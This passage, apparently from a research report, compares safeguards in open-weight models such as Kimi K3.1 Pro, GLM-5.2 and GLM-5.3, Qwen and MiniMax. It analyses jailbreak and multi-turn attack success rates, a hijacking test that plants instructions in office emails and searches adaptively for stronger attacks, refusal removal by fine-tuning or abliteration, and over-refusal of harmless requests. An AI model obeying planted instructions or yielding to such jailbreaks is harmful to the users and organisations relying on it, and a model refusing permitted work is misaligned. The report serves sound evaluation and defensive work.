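| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points. Since K3.1 Pro grew out of K3, its predecessor's score is a natural starting point for judging how much of the new skill Moonshot prevented:

$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3}=\frac{9.5}{57.2}\approx 0.17$$

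By this measure, Moonshot held back about a sixth of the increase. Percentage points are slightly misleading here because scores bunch together near 100%, and on a log-odds scale, which corrects for this, the share is about 27%. Either way, most of the increase came from training that was meant to contain no security material, though the filter may have missed some.

Moonshot's test may also have been very small. The four percentages correspond exactly to 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, the smallest total that fits, though a multiple of 21 would fit too. If there were 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by two. The 95% intervals would then run from 71% to 97% for the unfiltered version and from 60% to 92% for the released one. The gap could easily be due to chance, even if there were 42 tasks. The rise from K3 is much less likely to be chance, because K3's interval would end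 at 55% with 21 tasks, below the start of the released model's.

The figures are good evidence that K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3, but weak evidence that removing the data made a difference. The headline of AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) emphasizes the curb rather than the improvement over K3. A moderate effect is still plausible, since a model with less practice should do worse.

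Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks in Moonshot's test, so it is hard to know how dangerous K3.1 Pro's score of 81% makes it. K3 ran code of its choice on a third of the targets in that test but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test seems much easier, perhaps because of the hints, the repeated attempts or the choice of software. K3.1 Pro's score doesn't mean that it could break into Chrome four times out of five. Running ExploitBench on the released weights would give a much better measure of its improvement over K3.

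Moonshot does not present the model as harmless. AsiaOne quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argues that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software that nobody else reviews. The last point is somewhat persuasive, because an organisation with confidential code may not be able to send it to an American company's server.

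The argument is flawed because it compares only the models' capabilities and leaves out how people get access to them. An attacker who wants help from a leading closed model has to get past its filters and risks losing the account, but can run K3.1 Pro in private. A capability three months behind the frontier may therefore be new to the people those filters had kept out. By the same standard, Moonshot could also release a more dangerous open model whenever a stronger closed one came out.

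### Whether fine-tuning would restore the skill

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train the missing material back into K3.1 Pro, so the evidence comes from other models and mostly from biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data, then tried to restore the lost knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The models substantially resisted throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

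Later work also suggests that filtering is harder to undo than other safeguards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which undoing it took orders of magnitude more computing power. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and found that filtering outlasted attempts to erase knowledge after training. Actively suppressing the subject during the first stage of training was more durable still. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone.

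K3.1 Pro's exploit ability is probably easier to restore than these results suggest. The experiments kept the subject out of training from the beginning, while Moonshot filtered the later training of a model that could already solve a third of its exploit tasks. The released version solves most of them, so an attacker would only need to recover the last few points, and Moonshot's unfiltered version shows that ordinary security data can supply them.

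The model's size makes fine-tuning somewhat harder, because retraining 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of hardware. Yong and colleagues' $500 experiment on K2.5 shows that fine-tuning a large Kimi model can be cheap, but they were training it to stop refusing requests, and teaching a model a skill usually takes more data.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied by a search tool, and that none of the defences it tested withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. This gap is likely to be wider in hacking than in biology, because agents often have web access and people who disclose software flaws often publish explanations of them.

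### Which of Kimi's safeguards improved

Moonshot's removal concerned hacking, so trained refusals are the only known safeguard in K3.1 Pro's weights against chemical and biological misuse. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) found that direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, but up to 99.4% succeeded with one simple jailbreak.

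Kimi already handled direct requests well, so it has little room left to improve on them. K2.5 failed on 0.3% of the plain requests in ForesightSafety Bench. FAR.AI found the same rate for K3.1 Pro on different requests, so K3.1 Pro is not clearly better. K3's refusals seem less reliable when it works as an agent, since it did not fully refuse roughly 30% of openly malicious requests in the K2-Horizon comparison.

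Resistance to well-known role-play jailbreaks improved by a wide margin between K2 and K2.5, but the improvement doesn't seem to have extended to attacks in general. FAR.AI's 99.4% is a maximum, so K3.1 Pro may have done better in other parts of the test, but by that figure it is about level with the April preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro in FAR.AI's earlier test.

Customers of Moonshot's own service may get more protection, if Moonshot still runs the filter that Agarwal observed on K3.

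Protection against hacking by an agent has probably got worse overall. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot has not reported that K3.1 Pro declines such tasks more often. On Moonshot's own test, the share of exploit tasks the model can solve rose from a third with K3 to about four fifths with K3.1 Pro. Even if the removal worked as well as Moonshot reports, K3.1 Pro gives considerably more help than K3 to a person who wants to break into a computer.

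## GLM, Qwen and MiniMax

Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks, whereas Moonshot removed them from K3.1 Pro's later training. Z.ai relied on refusals, monitoring and a delayed release to limit the danger, so preventing misuse depends heavily on how well the model's refusals hold. The fullest evidence is CAISI's test of the previous model, GLM-5.2, which covers hacking, biology and agent hijacking on one set of weights.

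### GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI compared it with models including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Z.ai had published no safeguard or hijacking results of its own for GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 fully complied with a low percentage of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests under one common jailbreak. The best of 30 jailbreaks should be harder to withstand than a single one, so that difference probably doesn't make GLM-5.2 look safer by comparison. The difference in grading might, because fewer answers would count as "fully compliant" than as "responded to".

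The best jailbreak also tended to lower the share of relevant keywords in the model's answers. GLM-5.2 may have refused more often because the jailbreak was familiar, or it may have given less substantial answers, as Souly and colleagues found with other models. The jailbreak did not help the attacker on average, though a few answers may still have been detailed. CAISI used only public jailbreaks in this test and calls GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" to them. It wrote none specifically for GLM-5.2, so the test does not show how well the model would resist one.

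The refusals stopped when the work looked like ordinary engineering. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a public test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a maximum of 300.

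That count measures willingness, not skill. In a separate run on all 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit. With their filters off, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, earned 57.2%. A criminal could therefore have got GLM-5.2 to comply fully, but its skill was moderate.

GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The comparison among Chinese models is fairer because none of them had a filter, while filters on the American models could account for much of their advantage.

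CAISI describes the biology questions as sensitive, not as openly malicious like the hacking requests. Legitimate researchers might ask some of them, so the American models' lower answer rate may include some over-refusal. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 answers risky biology questions more often than American models do, but not how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon.

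CAISI did not test any model copies with their refusals removed. It mentions abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals, as one of several methods that work on any open-weight model.

### HijackEval and its adaptive version

CAISI built a private test, HijackEval, to measure agent hijacking. The model works as an office assistant in a simulated workspace, with tools to read and act on invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants an attack in one of these, gives the model an ordinary job and checks whether it carries out any part of the attacker's task instead.

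The main version uses 31 attacks from public sources. CAISI combined four attacker tasks with three places to hide the attack, then chose the best attack for each model in each of the 12 combinations. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

The true rate could be above zero even though the score was zero. CAISI gives the number of combinations, 12, but not the number of scenarios, so the upper limit on the true rate can't be determined. The 95% upper limit would be about 24% with one scenario per combination and about 3% with ten.

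Public attacks are also a weak test, as CAISI had learned from its earlier hijacking experiment. HijackEval therefore has an adaptive version, in which an automated system writes an attack, tries it on the model and uses the result to look for a stronger one. CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack against the number of attacks tried, and repeated the search five times because a search can find a strong attack early by chance.

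GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attack iterations than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran this version of the test with only one attacker task and one hiding place, so the ranking might change with a different task. CAISI describes GLM-5.2 as "probably" more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models in one part of the assessment, and "potentially" so in the summary.

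GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on several of CAISI's capability tests, including 91.4% and 90.4% on graduate-level science questions, so general ability does not obviously explain GLM-5.2's lead. CAISI offers no explanation, but Z.ai may have trained the model specifically to ignore instructions in the data it reads.

Resistance to hijacking is more useful in an open-weight model than resistance to misuse. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals. A company that uses the model to sort email wants the agent to keep following its instructions, so it has no reason to remove the resistance to hijacking. The attacker is an outsider who has to get past whatever the company runs.

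Open weights help that outsider in one way: they can download the same model and search for a working attack in private, for as many iterations as their hardware allows, before sending any email. Someone attacking a closed model has to search through the developer's service, where the developer can notice thousands of failed attempts. Because GLM-5.2 withstands more iterations, finding an attack takes more work, but the same result would hinder attackers more if the model were closed.

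### Results for earlier GLM releases

Testers have published results for several earlier GLM models, but each comes from a different test.

| Release | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | AIR-Bench | 0.55, where 1 is best |
| GLM-4.7 | ForesightSafety Bench | Failed on 3.0% of plain requests, 2.4% of jailbroken ones and 80.0% of mass-harm scenarios |
| GLM-5.1 | ELBench | 99.0 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, 70.5 for resisting jailbreaks |
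| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Complied with few hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak, but refused no exploit tasks |

These results suggest that GLM models have refused most plain harmful requests since at least GLM-4.7, but they don't form a trend. GLM-4.5-Air's lower score may reflect an earlier stage of Z.ai's refusal training, the wide range of policies that AIR-Bench covers, or the model's size, since Air is the smaller version of GLM-4.5. Testers also used Air for the multi-turn attacks, so those results may not describe the full model.

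Jailbreak resistance is harder to judge. GLM-4.7 scored 2.4% and GLM-5.1 scored 70.5 out of 100, but the two tests used different jailbreaks and kinds of grading, so the gap may not reflect a sharp decline in resistance. GLM-5.2 did well against public jailbreaks, but that result covers only hacking.

There is weak evidence that Z.ai's models have become better at refusing weapons requests. In ForesightSafety Bench, GLM-4.7 failed on far more of the mass-harm scenarios than Kimi K2.5, which failed on 55.0%. In CAISI's biology test of later models, GLM-5.2 did better than Kimi K2.6. Z.ai's refusals may have improved, or Moonshot's may have weakened. But the mass-harm scenarios also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the difference in subjects could explain why the order changed. Running CAISI's biology questions on GLM-4.7, whose weights are still available, would help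 show which explanation is right.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights two weeks later, on 28 August, as planned. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed the two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and planned to widen that group gradually.

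GLM-5.3's hacking skill was partly deliberate. According to Axios, Z.ai let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments so that it would get better at finding flaws. In its model card, Z.ai lists the skill under "Emergent Cyber Capability" and says it grew faster than expected. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai intended the improvement but not its size. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole gain came from later training. Moonshot removed security exercises from that stage of its own training.

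In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, where the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. According to Z.ai's model card, the ExploitBench score combines the model's results on each task across three rounds, which tends to give a higher score than a single round. But Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 is three points above CAISI's, so the set-up alone cannot explain a rise of 30 points.

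GLM-5.3 remained behind the best American model at turning flaws into attacks. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Z.ai's figures for that model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and 83.8% on CyberGym. The CyberGym result is a tie, because GLM-5.3's score could vary by nearly two points either way by chance. In a third test, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks for 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, and Mythos 5 did so for 247.

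*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models of this kind would probably make the threat much worse. The article counters that early tests of other open models suggest the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3, which never managed to run code of its choice on any ExploitBench target. But K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, well below the figure Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3, so its failures don't show what the stronger model can do.

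Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai had added safeguards that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said these measures would distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching or authorised testing.

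Of these, only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It can enforce this on its own service by checking who is asking, but on a downloaded copy the restriction would work only if the public weights lacked those skills, and they seem to have kept them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, three weeks after the weights came out, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model after release.

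The delay could still help by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and argued that small security teams should have the same tools as the large organisations that get access to Mythos. This is a reasonable case for sharing the model with defenders, but a weaker one for sharing it with everyone two weeks later, because maintainers need time to write and test a fix, and users need time to install it. Anthropic's partners had about four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

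### Attacks on GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested the released model's safeguards and published their results on 29 September. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models of this kind, so it had an interest in the result, but other researchers can check the result because GLM-5.3's weights are public. The comparison with Claude is flawed, as such comparisons usually are, because safeguarded Claude models run behind filters and a private copy of GLM-5.3 does not.

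GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's hacking requests, even under the best public jailbreak, while GLM-5.3 did much worse in Anthropic's tests. More training on security tasks may have weakened GLM-5.3's refusals, but the difference could also come from the tests. GLM-5.2 complied with every exploit task that CAISI gave it without a malicious framing, so it might have done just as badly in Anthropic's tests if they resembled those tasks more than CAISI's single questions. Testing both models with the same attacks would show whether the refusals got worse.

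GLM-5.3 poses a greater risk than GLM-5.2, however its refusals have changed, because it is better at writing exploits. GLM-5.2 was willing to write them but earned only about a fifth of the credit on ExploitBench. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 earns more than half, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the set-ups differ. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", though they acknowledge that it can also help defenders. Their conclusion is fair for someone who intends to misuse the model, but too strong for a casual user, whom a trained refusal may still deter.

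### Qwen from Qwen2.5 to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba releases so many models that a "Qwen" score often depends as much on which model was tested as on its generation. ForesightSafety Bench is the most useful test for comparing Qwen models over time because it tested Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Max on the same requests.

All three models almost always refused plain harmful requests. Under the role-play jailbreaks, with 1,500 attempts per model, the failure rate rose with each model, from 4.7% to 8.8% and then 11.1%. The first increase is too large to be chance unless the attempts were much less independent than they look, while the second is of borderline statistical significance.

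The order reversed on jailbroken science questions, where Qwen2.5 failed on 20.9%, Qwen3-235B on 15.6% and Qwen3-Max on 6.4%. The newer models also failed less often on the mass-harm scenarios, with rates of 77.8%, 69.4% and 5.6% in the same order. These percentages would fit 28, 25 and 2 failures out of 36 scenarios, the smallest total that produces all three. If there were 36, the first two models differed by only three scenarios, which is too few to mean much. Qwen3-Max's failure rate is clearly lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 18%.

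The three models differ in size as well as age, so we can't conclude that Alibaba strengthened its safeguards on dangerous science and neglected everyday misuse. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and uses all of them for every word. Qwen3-235B has more than three times as many but uses only about 22 billion at a time. Qwen3-Max has over a trillion. A larger model may be better at spotting a disguised request, but it may also be better at playing the role that a jailbreak assigns to it.

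Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Max are both Qwen3 models, but their failure rates on the mass-harm scenarios differ by 64 percentage points. Qwen3-235B and the older Qwen2.5-72B differ by only eight points. The step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 therefore matters far less here than whatever sets Qwen3-Max apart, which could be its size, its training or a filter on Alibaba's service.

A score for "Qwen3-235B" could belong to any of three models. Alibaba released the first in April 2025 as one model that could answer with or without reasoning. In July it replaced this with two separate models of the same size, one for each mode. The name "Qwen3" also covers the 32-billion-parameter model that testers used for multi-turn attacks. Comparing Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3-32B, both run from downloaded weights, would be a cleaner test of progress because they have nearly the same size and design.

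Qwen3.5 can't be compared with earlier Qwen releases on either benchmark, because ForesightSafety Bench did not include it and C-SafeQA included no earlier Qwen. The two tests differ too much to compare Qwen3.5's unsafe rate of 11.7% on C-SafeQA's disguised prompts with Qwen3-Max's 11.1% on ForesightSafety Bench.

Alibaba released its next large open model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026. In Z.ai's model card, it scores 78.5% on CyberGym, slightly above GLM-5.2. Z.ai measured only capability, but a model this good at finding flaws should also be tested for refusals, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

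Alibaba went back to keeping its top model's weights closed with Qwen4-Max in November. A low failure rate could therefore come from the model, a filter on Alibaba's service, or both. Qwen3-Max is the natural comparison because its weights are also closed. Comparing Qwen4-Max with a downloaded copy of Qwen3.5 would exaggerate Alibaba's progress if the service blocks some requests. Even an accurate score for Qwen4-Max would be little guide to the safeguards in the smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba has promised to release openly.

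### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba also publishes a filter, Qwen3Guard, that other hosts can use. Released in September 2025, it is a set of open-weight classifiers that label what a user or a chatbot has written. They are built on small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters.

One version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, checks a user's request, either alone or with the chatbot's reply. It returns a label of "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names the type of problem, such as violence, illegal acts or self-harm. When given a reply, it also reports whether the reply is a refusal. The software around the chatbot then acts on these results, for instance by showing the reply or replacing it with an error message.

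The "controversial" label lets hosts choose how strict to be. A children's tutoring service can block everything with that label, while a research tool can let it through. The stricter setting causes more over-refusal but misses less harm, so two companies running the same Qwen model with the same filter can get different safety scores. The classifier reports politically sensitive topics as a separate category, so a host that cares only about misuse can ignore that category.

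The other version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it, so the host can stop an answer soon after it turns harmful. This reduces the late blocking that Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese chat services, though it cannot retract the words that came before the warning.

Qwen3Guard is a classifier that comes as a separate download, and Qwen's weights run without it. A company that wants its protection has to install it, send each request and reply through it, and write code to act on its labels. Like any system-level safeguard, Qwen3Guard does not make a private copy of Qwen harder to misuse.

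Hosts that install it should not expect complete protection either. If a filter caught 63.5% of Qwen3.5's unsafe answers to disguised prompts, the overall share that the best classifier in C-SafeQA recognised, the rate reaching users would fall from 11.7% to

$$11.7\% \times (1-0.635) \approx 4.3\%$$

That would be a worthwhile reduction, but about one disguised prompt in 23 would still work. The filter would also block some harmless answers.

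### MiniMax and the question of over-refusal

There is too little evidence to establish a trend in MiniMax's safeguards. The company released M2 in October 2025 and M2.5 in February 2026. The strongest evidence comes from C-SafeQA, in which M2.5 answered 13.7% of disguised prompts unsafely, about half DeepSeek V3.2's rate. C-SafeQA did not include M2, so we can't tell from it whether M2.5 was an improvement. Concordia AI reported a falling risk index for MiniMax, but that report covered the third quarter of 2025, before either model came out.

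M2.5's good score also depends heavily on how often it refused. Leaving out safe refusals, 27% of its answers in C-SafeQA were unsafe, the same share as DeepSeek's. If MiniMax had given safe refusals as rarely as DeepSeek, in about 12% of its answers, and had otherwise behaved the same, its unsafe rate over all prompts would have been about

$$0.27 \times (1-0.12) \approx 0.24$$

or 24%, instead of the 12.9% that Yang and colleagues measured. DeepSeek's rate was 23.6%, so MiniMax's entire advantage on this measure comes from refusing. The estimate may even be too kind to MiniMax. If the model refused the riskiest prompts, as it should, answering them would have produced more unsafe answers than the 27% assumes.

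MiniMax still did slightly better than DeepSeek when only answers of practical use to an attacker were counted. Among answers that were not safe refusals, about 12% of MiniMax's were both unsafe and useful, compared with about 16% of DeepSeek's.

A score that depends on refusals is not necessarily bad, because safeguards are meant to refuse harmful requests. But C-SafeQA contains only risky prompts, so it can't be used to tell whether MiniMax also refuses harmless requests.

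C-SafeQA defines harm so broadly that a model would get credit for refusing to translate a sentence in praise of smoking, which many users would call over-refusal. Some of MiniMax's refusals may be of this kind, and so may some of those by Qwen3.5, which refused about as often.

GLM-5.1's results in ELBench show that a model can refuse harmful requests often without refusing too many harmless ones. Testing MiniMax's M2 and M2.5 on C-SafeQA's disguised prompts and ELBench's harmless requests would show whether the safeguards improved between releases and how often they block ordinary users' harmless requests.

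## Chinese and Western open-weight models compared

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, which differed from it both in country of origin and in running behind filters. Comparing open-weight models with each other largely removes the second difference. The main Western open-weight models are OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi, Nvidia's Nemotron and the models of the French company Mistral.

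Keeping a model's weights private doesn't by itself make it robust. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed American models for Cisco and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. They set out to measure the models rather than finished products with added filters and instructions, so most of the spread probably comes from training and settings. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate by 44.83 percentage points. A Chinese open-weight model could therefore look strong or weak depending on which closed American model it was compared with.

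### How a multi-turn attack differs from a single message

In a single-message test, the model receives the whole request at once and has one chance to refuse it. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation, so the attacker can adapt to each reply, for instance by changing approach after a refusal.

The model therefore has to assess where the conversation is heading as well as the latest request. Its earlier replies are part of its input, so after helping with several steps, it may treat the next one as no different from the earlier ones. A model trained mainly to refuse single requests gets little training in detecting where a conversation is heading.

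### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested three Chinese and five Western models for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single messages, drawn at random from a private collection. In a multi-turn test, they pursued 96 malicious aims, such as spreading misinformation or stealing data, using five general strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation.

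OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both played the attacker, adapting its messages to the replies, and judged whether each attack had achieved its aim. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

The table gives the attack success rates in percent, from the most to the least robust in conversation.

| Model (developer) | Country | Parameters | Released | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
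| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | US | 1 billion | March 2025 | 15.33 | 25.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | US | 21 billion | August 2025 | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | China | 106 billion | July 2025 | 7.42 | 48.36 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | US | 14 billion | December 2024 | 6.35 | 54.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | China | 671 billion | August 2025 | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | China | 32 billion | April 2025 | 12.70 | 86.18 |
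| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | US | 70 billion | December 2024 | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | France | 123 billion | July 2024 | 21.97 | 92.78 |

The models fall into two groups, each of which includes both Chinese and Western models. Each of the five strategies succeeded more than 71% of the time against Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and none succeeded more than 61% of the time against the other four models.

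On average, multi-turn attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time against the Chinese models and 59.9% against the Western ones. Most of that gap comes from Gemma 3 1B, by far the smallest model in the test. Without it, the Western average rises to 68.4%. Single-message attacks succeeded slightly less often against the Chinese models, averaging 12.7% compared with 13.3% for the Western ones.

Single-message results did not reliably predict how models handled multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can continue the conversation. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tied on single messages, with about 65 failures each, but Phi-4 did 14.5 points worse in multi-turn attacks. Gemma 3 1B ranked only fifth on single messages, behind Qwen3-32B, but ranked first in multi-turn attacks, where Qwen failed more than three times as often.

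Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single messages. The ratios in their own results run from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. These ratios don't isolate the effect of conversation, because the two tests used different requests. A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If each turn were an independent attempt with Qwen3-32B's single-message success rate of 12.7%, the chance of at least one success in five or ten turns would be

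$$1-0.873^{5}\approx 0.49 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-0.873^{10}\approx 0.74$$

The actual figure was 86%, so repetition might explain much of the rise but probably not all of it. The calculation is rough because turns are not independent and many contain no harmful request. Sending the single messages several times would have given a fairer baseline, and Chang and colleagues suggest doing so in future research.

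The number of conversations is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 "across all models", which would mean about 62 per model if the total were split among the eight models. The 95% intervals for gpt-oss-20b (28% to 52%) and GLM-4.5-Air (36% to 60%) would then overlap heavily. But 96 aims and five strategies make 480 combinations, so 499 may well be the number for each model. In that case, the difference between gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.5-Air would be too large to attribute to chance. The gap between the two groups holds either way.

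An old model that grades its own attacks will make mistakes, and Cisco warns of both false positives and false negatives. A more capable attacker might also have succeeded more often. Cisco sells tools that protect against such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that models need them, though this does not obviously favour one country's models over another's.

### Size and age

Gemma 3 1B may have done well because it is not very capable. A model with one billion parameters can lose track of a long conversation, or give an answer too poor for the grader to count as harmful help. Chang and colleagues instead credit Google's attention to safety, but they tested only one size of Gemma and left the effect of size to later work.

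*JailBound* (2026), a later jailbreak test, includes several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. It gives each model an average attack score, which is higher when attacks work better. Gemma 3 scored 17.8 at 1B parameters, 38.4 at 4B, 57.8 at 12B and 29.8 at 27B. Qwen3.5 shows a similar pattern, with 22.6 at 0.8B, 63.4 at 9B and 27.0 at 35B. Cisco's result for the smallest Gemma therefore probably overstates how well the family as a whole resists attacks.

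Small models don't always look safe, however. In *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), the security company F5 tested eight Qwen3.5 models on an index where a higher score means more resistance. The two smallest scored below 2, and the largest scored 92.37. The findings may conflict because small models often fail to refuse but also fail to help. Such a model would score badly if graded on whether it refuses, but well if graded on whether its answers are useful for causing harm.

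*JailBound* also tested models of nearly the same size. Gemma 3 27B scored 29.8, Qwen3.5-27B 37.9 and Mistral Small 24B 56.0, so the Chinese model came between two Western ones. At four billion parameters, Gemma again did somewhat better than Qwen, scoring 38.4 to Qwen's 45.2.

Age may account for part of Mistral's last place in Cisco's test. Mistral Large 2 came out 13 months before gpt-oss-20b, and developers learned more about jailbreaks in that time. Age explains much less about the other models' results. DeepSeek V3.1 was as new as gpt-oss-20b but failed twice as often in conversation. Phi-4 did 33 points better than Llama 3.3, though both date from December 2024.

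### gpt-oss and DeepSeek in CAISI's 2025 evaluation

One of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, gpt-oss, was open-weight. NIST gives only a combined figure for the four, 8% under the jailbreak that succeeded 94% of the time against R1-0528, but it still limits how badly gpt-oss can have done. If the 8% is a simple average, gpt-oss's rate was at most

$$4 \times 8\% = 32\%$$

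even if GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 never failed. The range of 5 to 12% in TechRepublic would place gpt-oss much lower if it covers each model separately.

In CAISI's evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was far harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's. A closed model's filter can't explain that gap, so OpenAI's training of gpt-oss probably does. The evaluation is good evidence about these two developers, but it did not test Qwen, GLM or any Western open-weight family besides gpt-oss.

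In Cisco's tests, gpt-oss also resisted attacks better than DeepSeek, but by a smaller margin. On single messages, attacks succeeded 18.07% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1 and 6.35% against gpt-oss-20b. The gap is probably narrower because Cisco, like the FlagEval team, averaged over many attacks instead of using one that worked especially well on DeepSeek.

Part of gpt-oss's lead in robustness may come from refusing more of everything. In *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite covering safety, security and privacy, both sizes of gpt-oss scored notably badly on over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless questions. Llama 3.3 70B did best of the open-weight models on harmless questions, although it was among the easiest to attack in Cisco's test.

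### AIR-Bench scores from November 2025

AIR-Bench tests whether models refuse requests that break rules drawn from government regulations and company policies. Stanford publishes the results through HELM, its collection of model evaluations. The Future of Life Institute reported the scores below in November 2025. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights | Average |
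|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Meta's Llama did worse than Alibaba's Qwen in every category and better than Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's model. The Chinese models differ from one another more than Llama differs from Qwen. They differ most in the system and operational category, which includes hacking, where Qwen scored more than twice as high as GLM or DeepSeek.

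Some closed models scored lower than open-weight ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 0.93 and 0.90, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.74, below Qwen, and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40, below all four open-weight models. An average for "American models" would therefore combine the best scores in the test with the worst.

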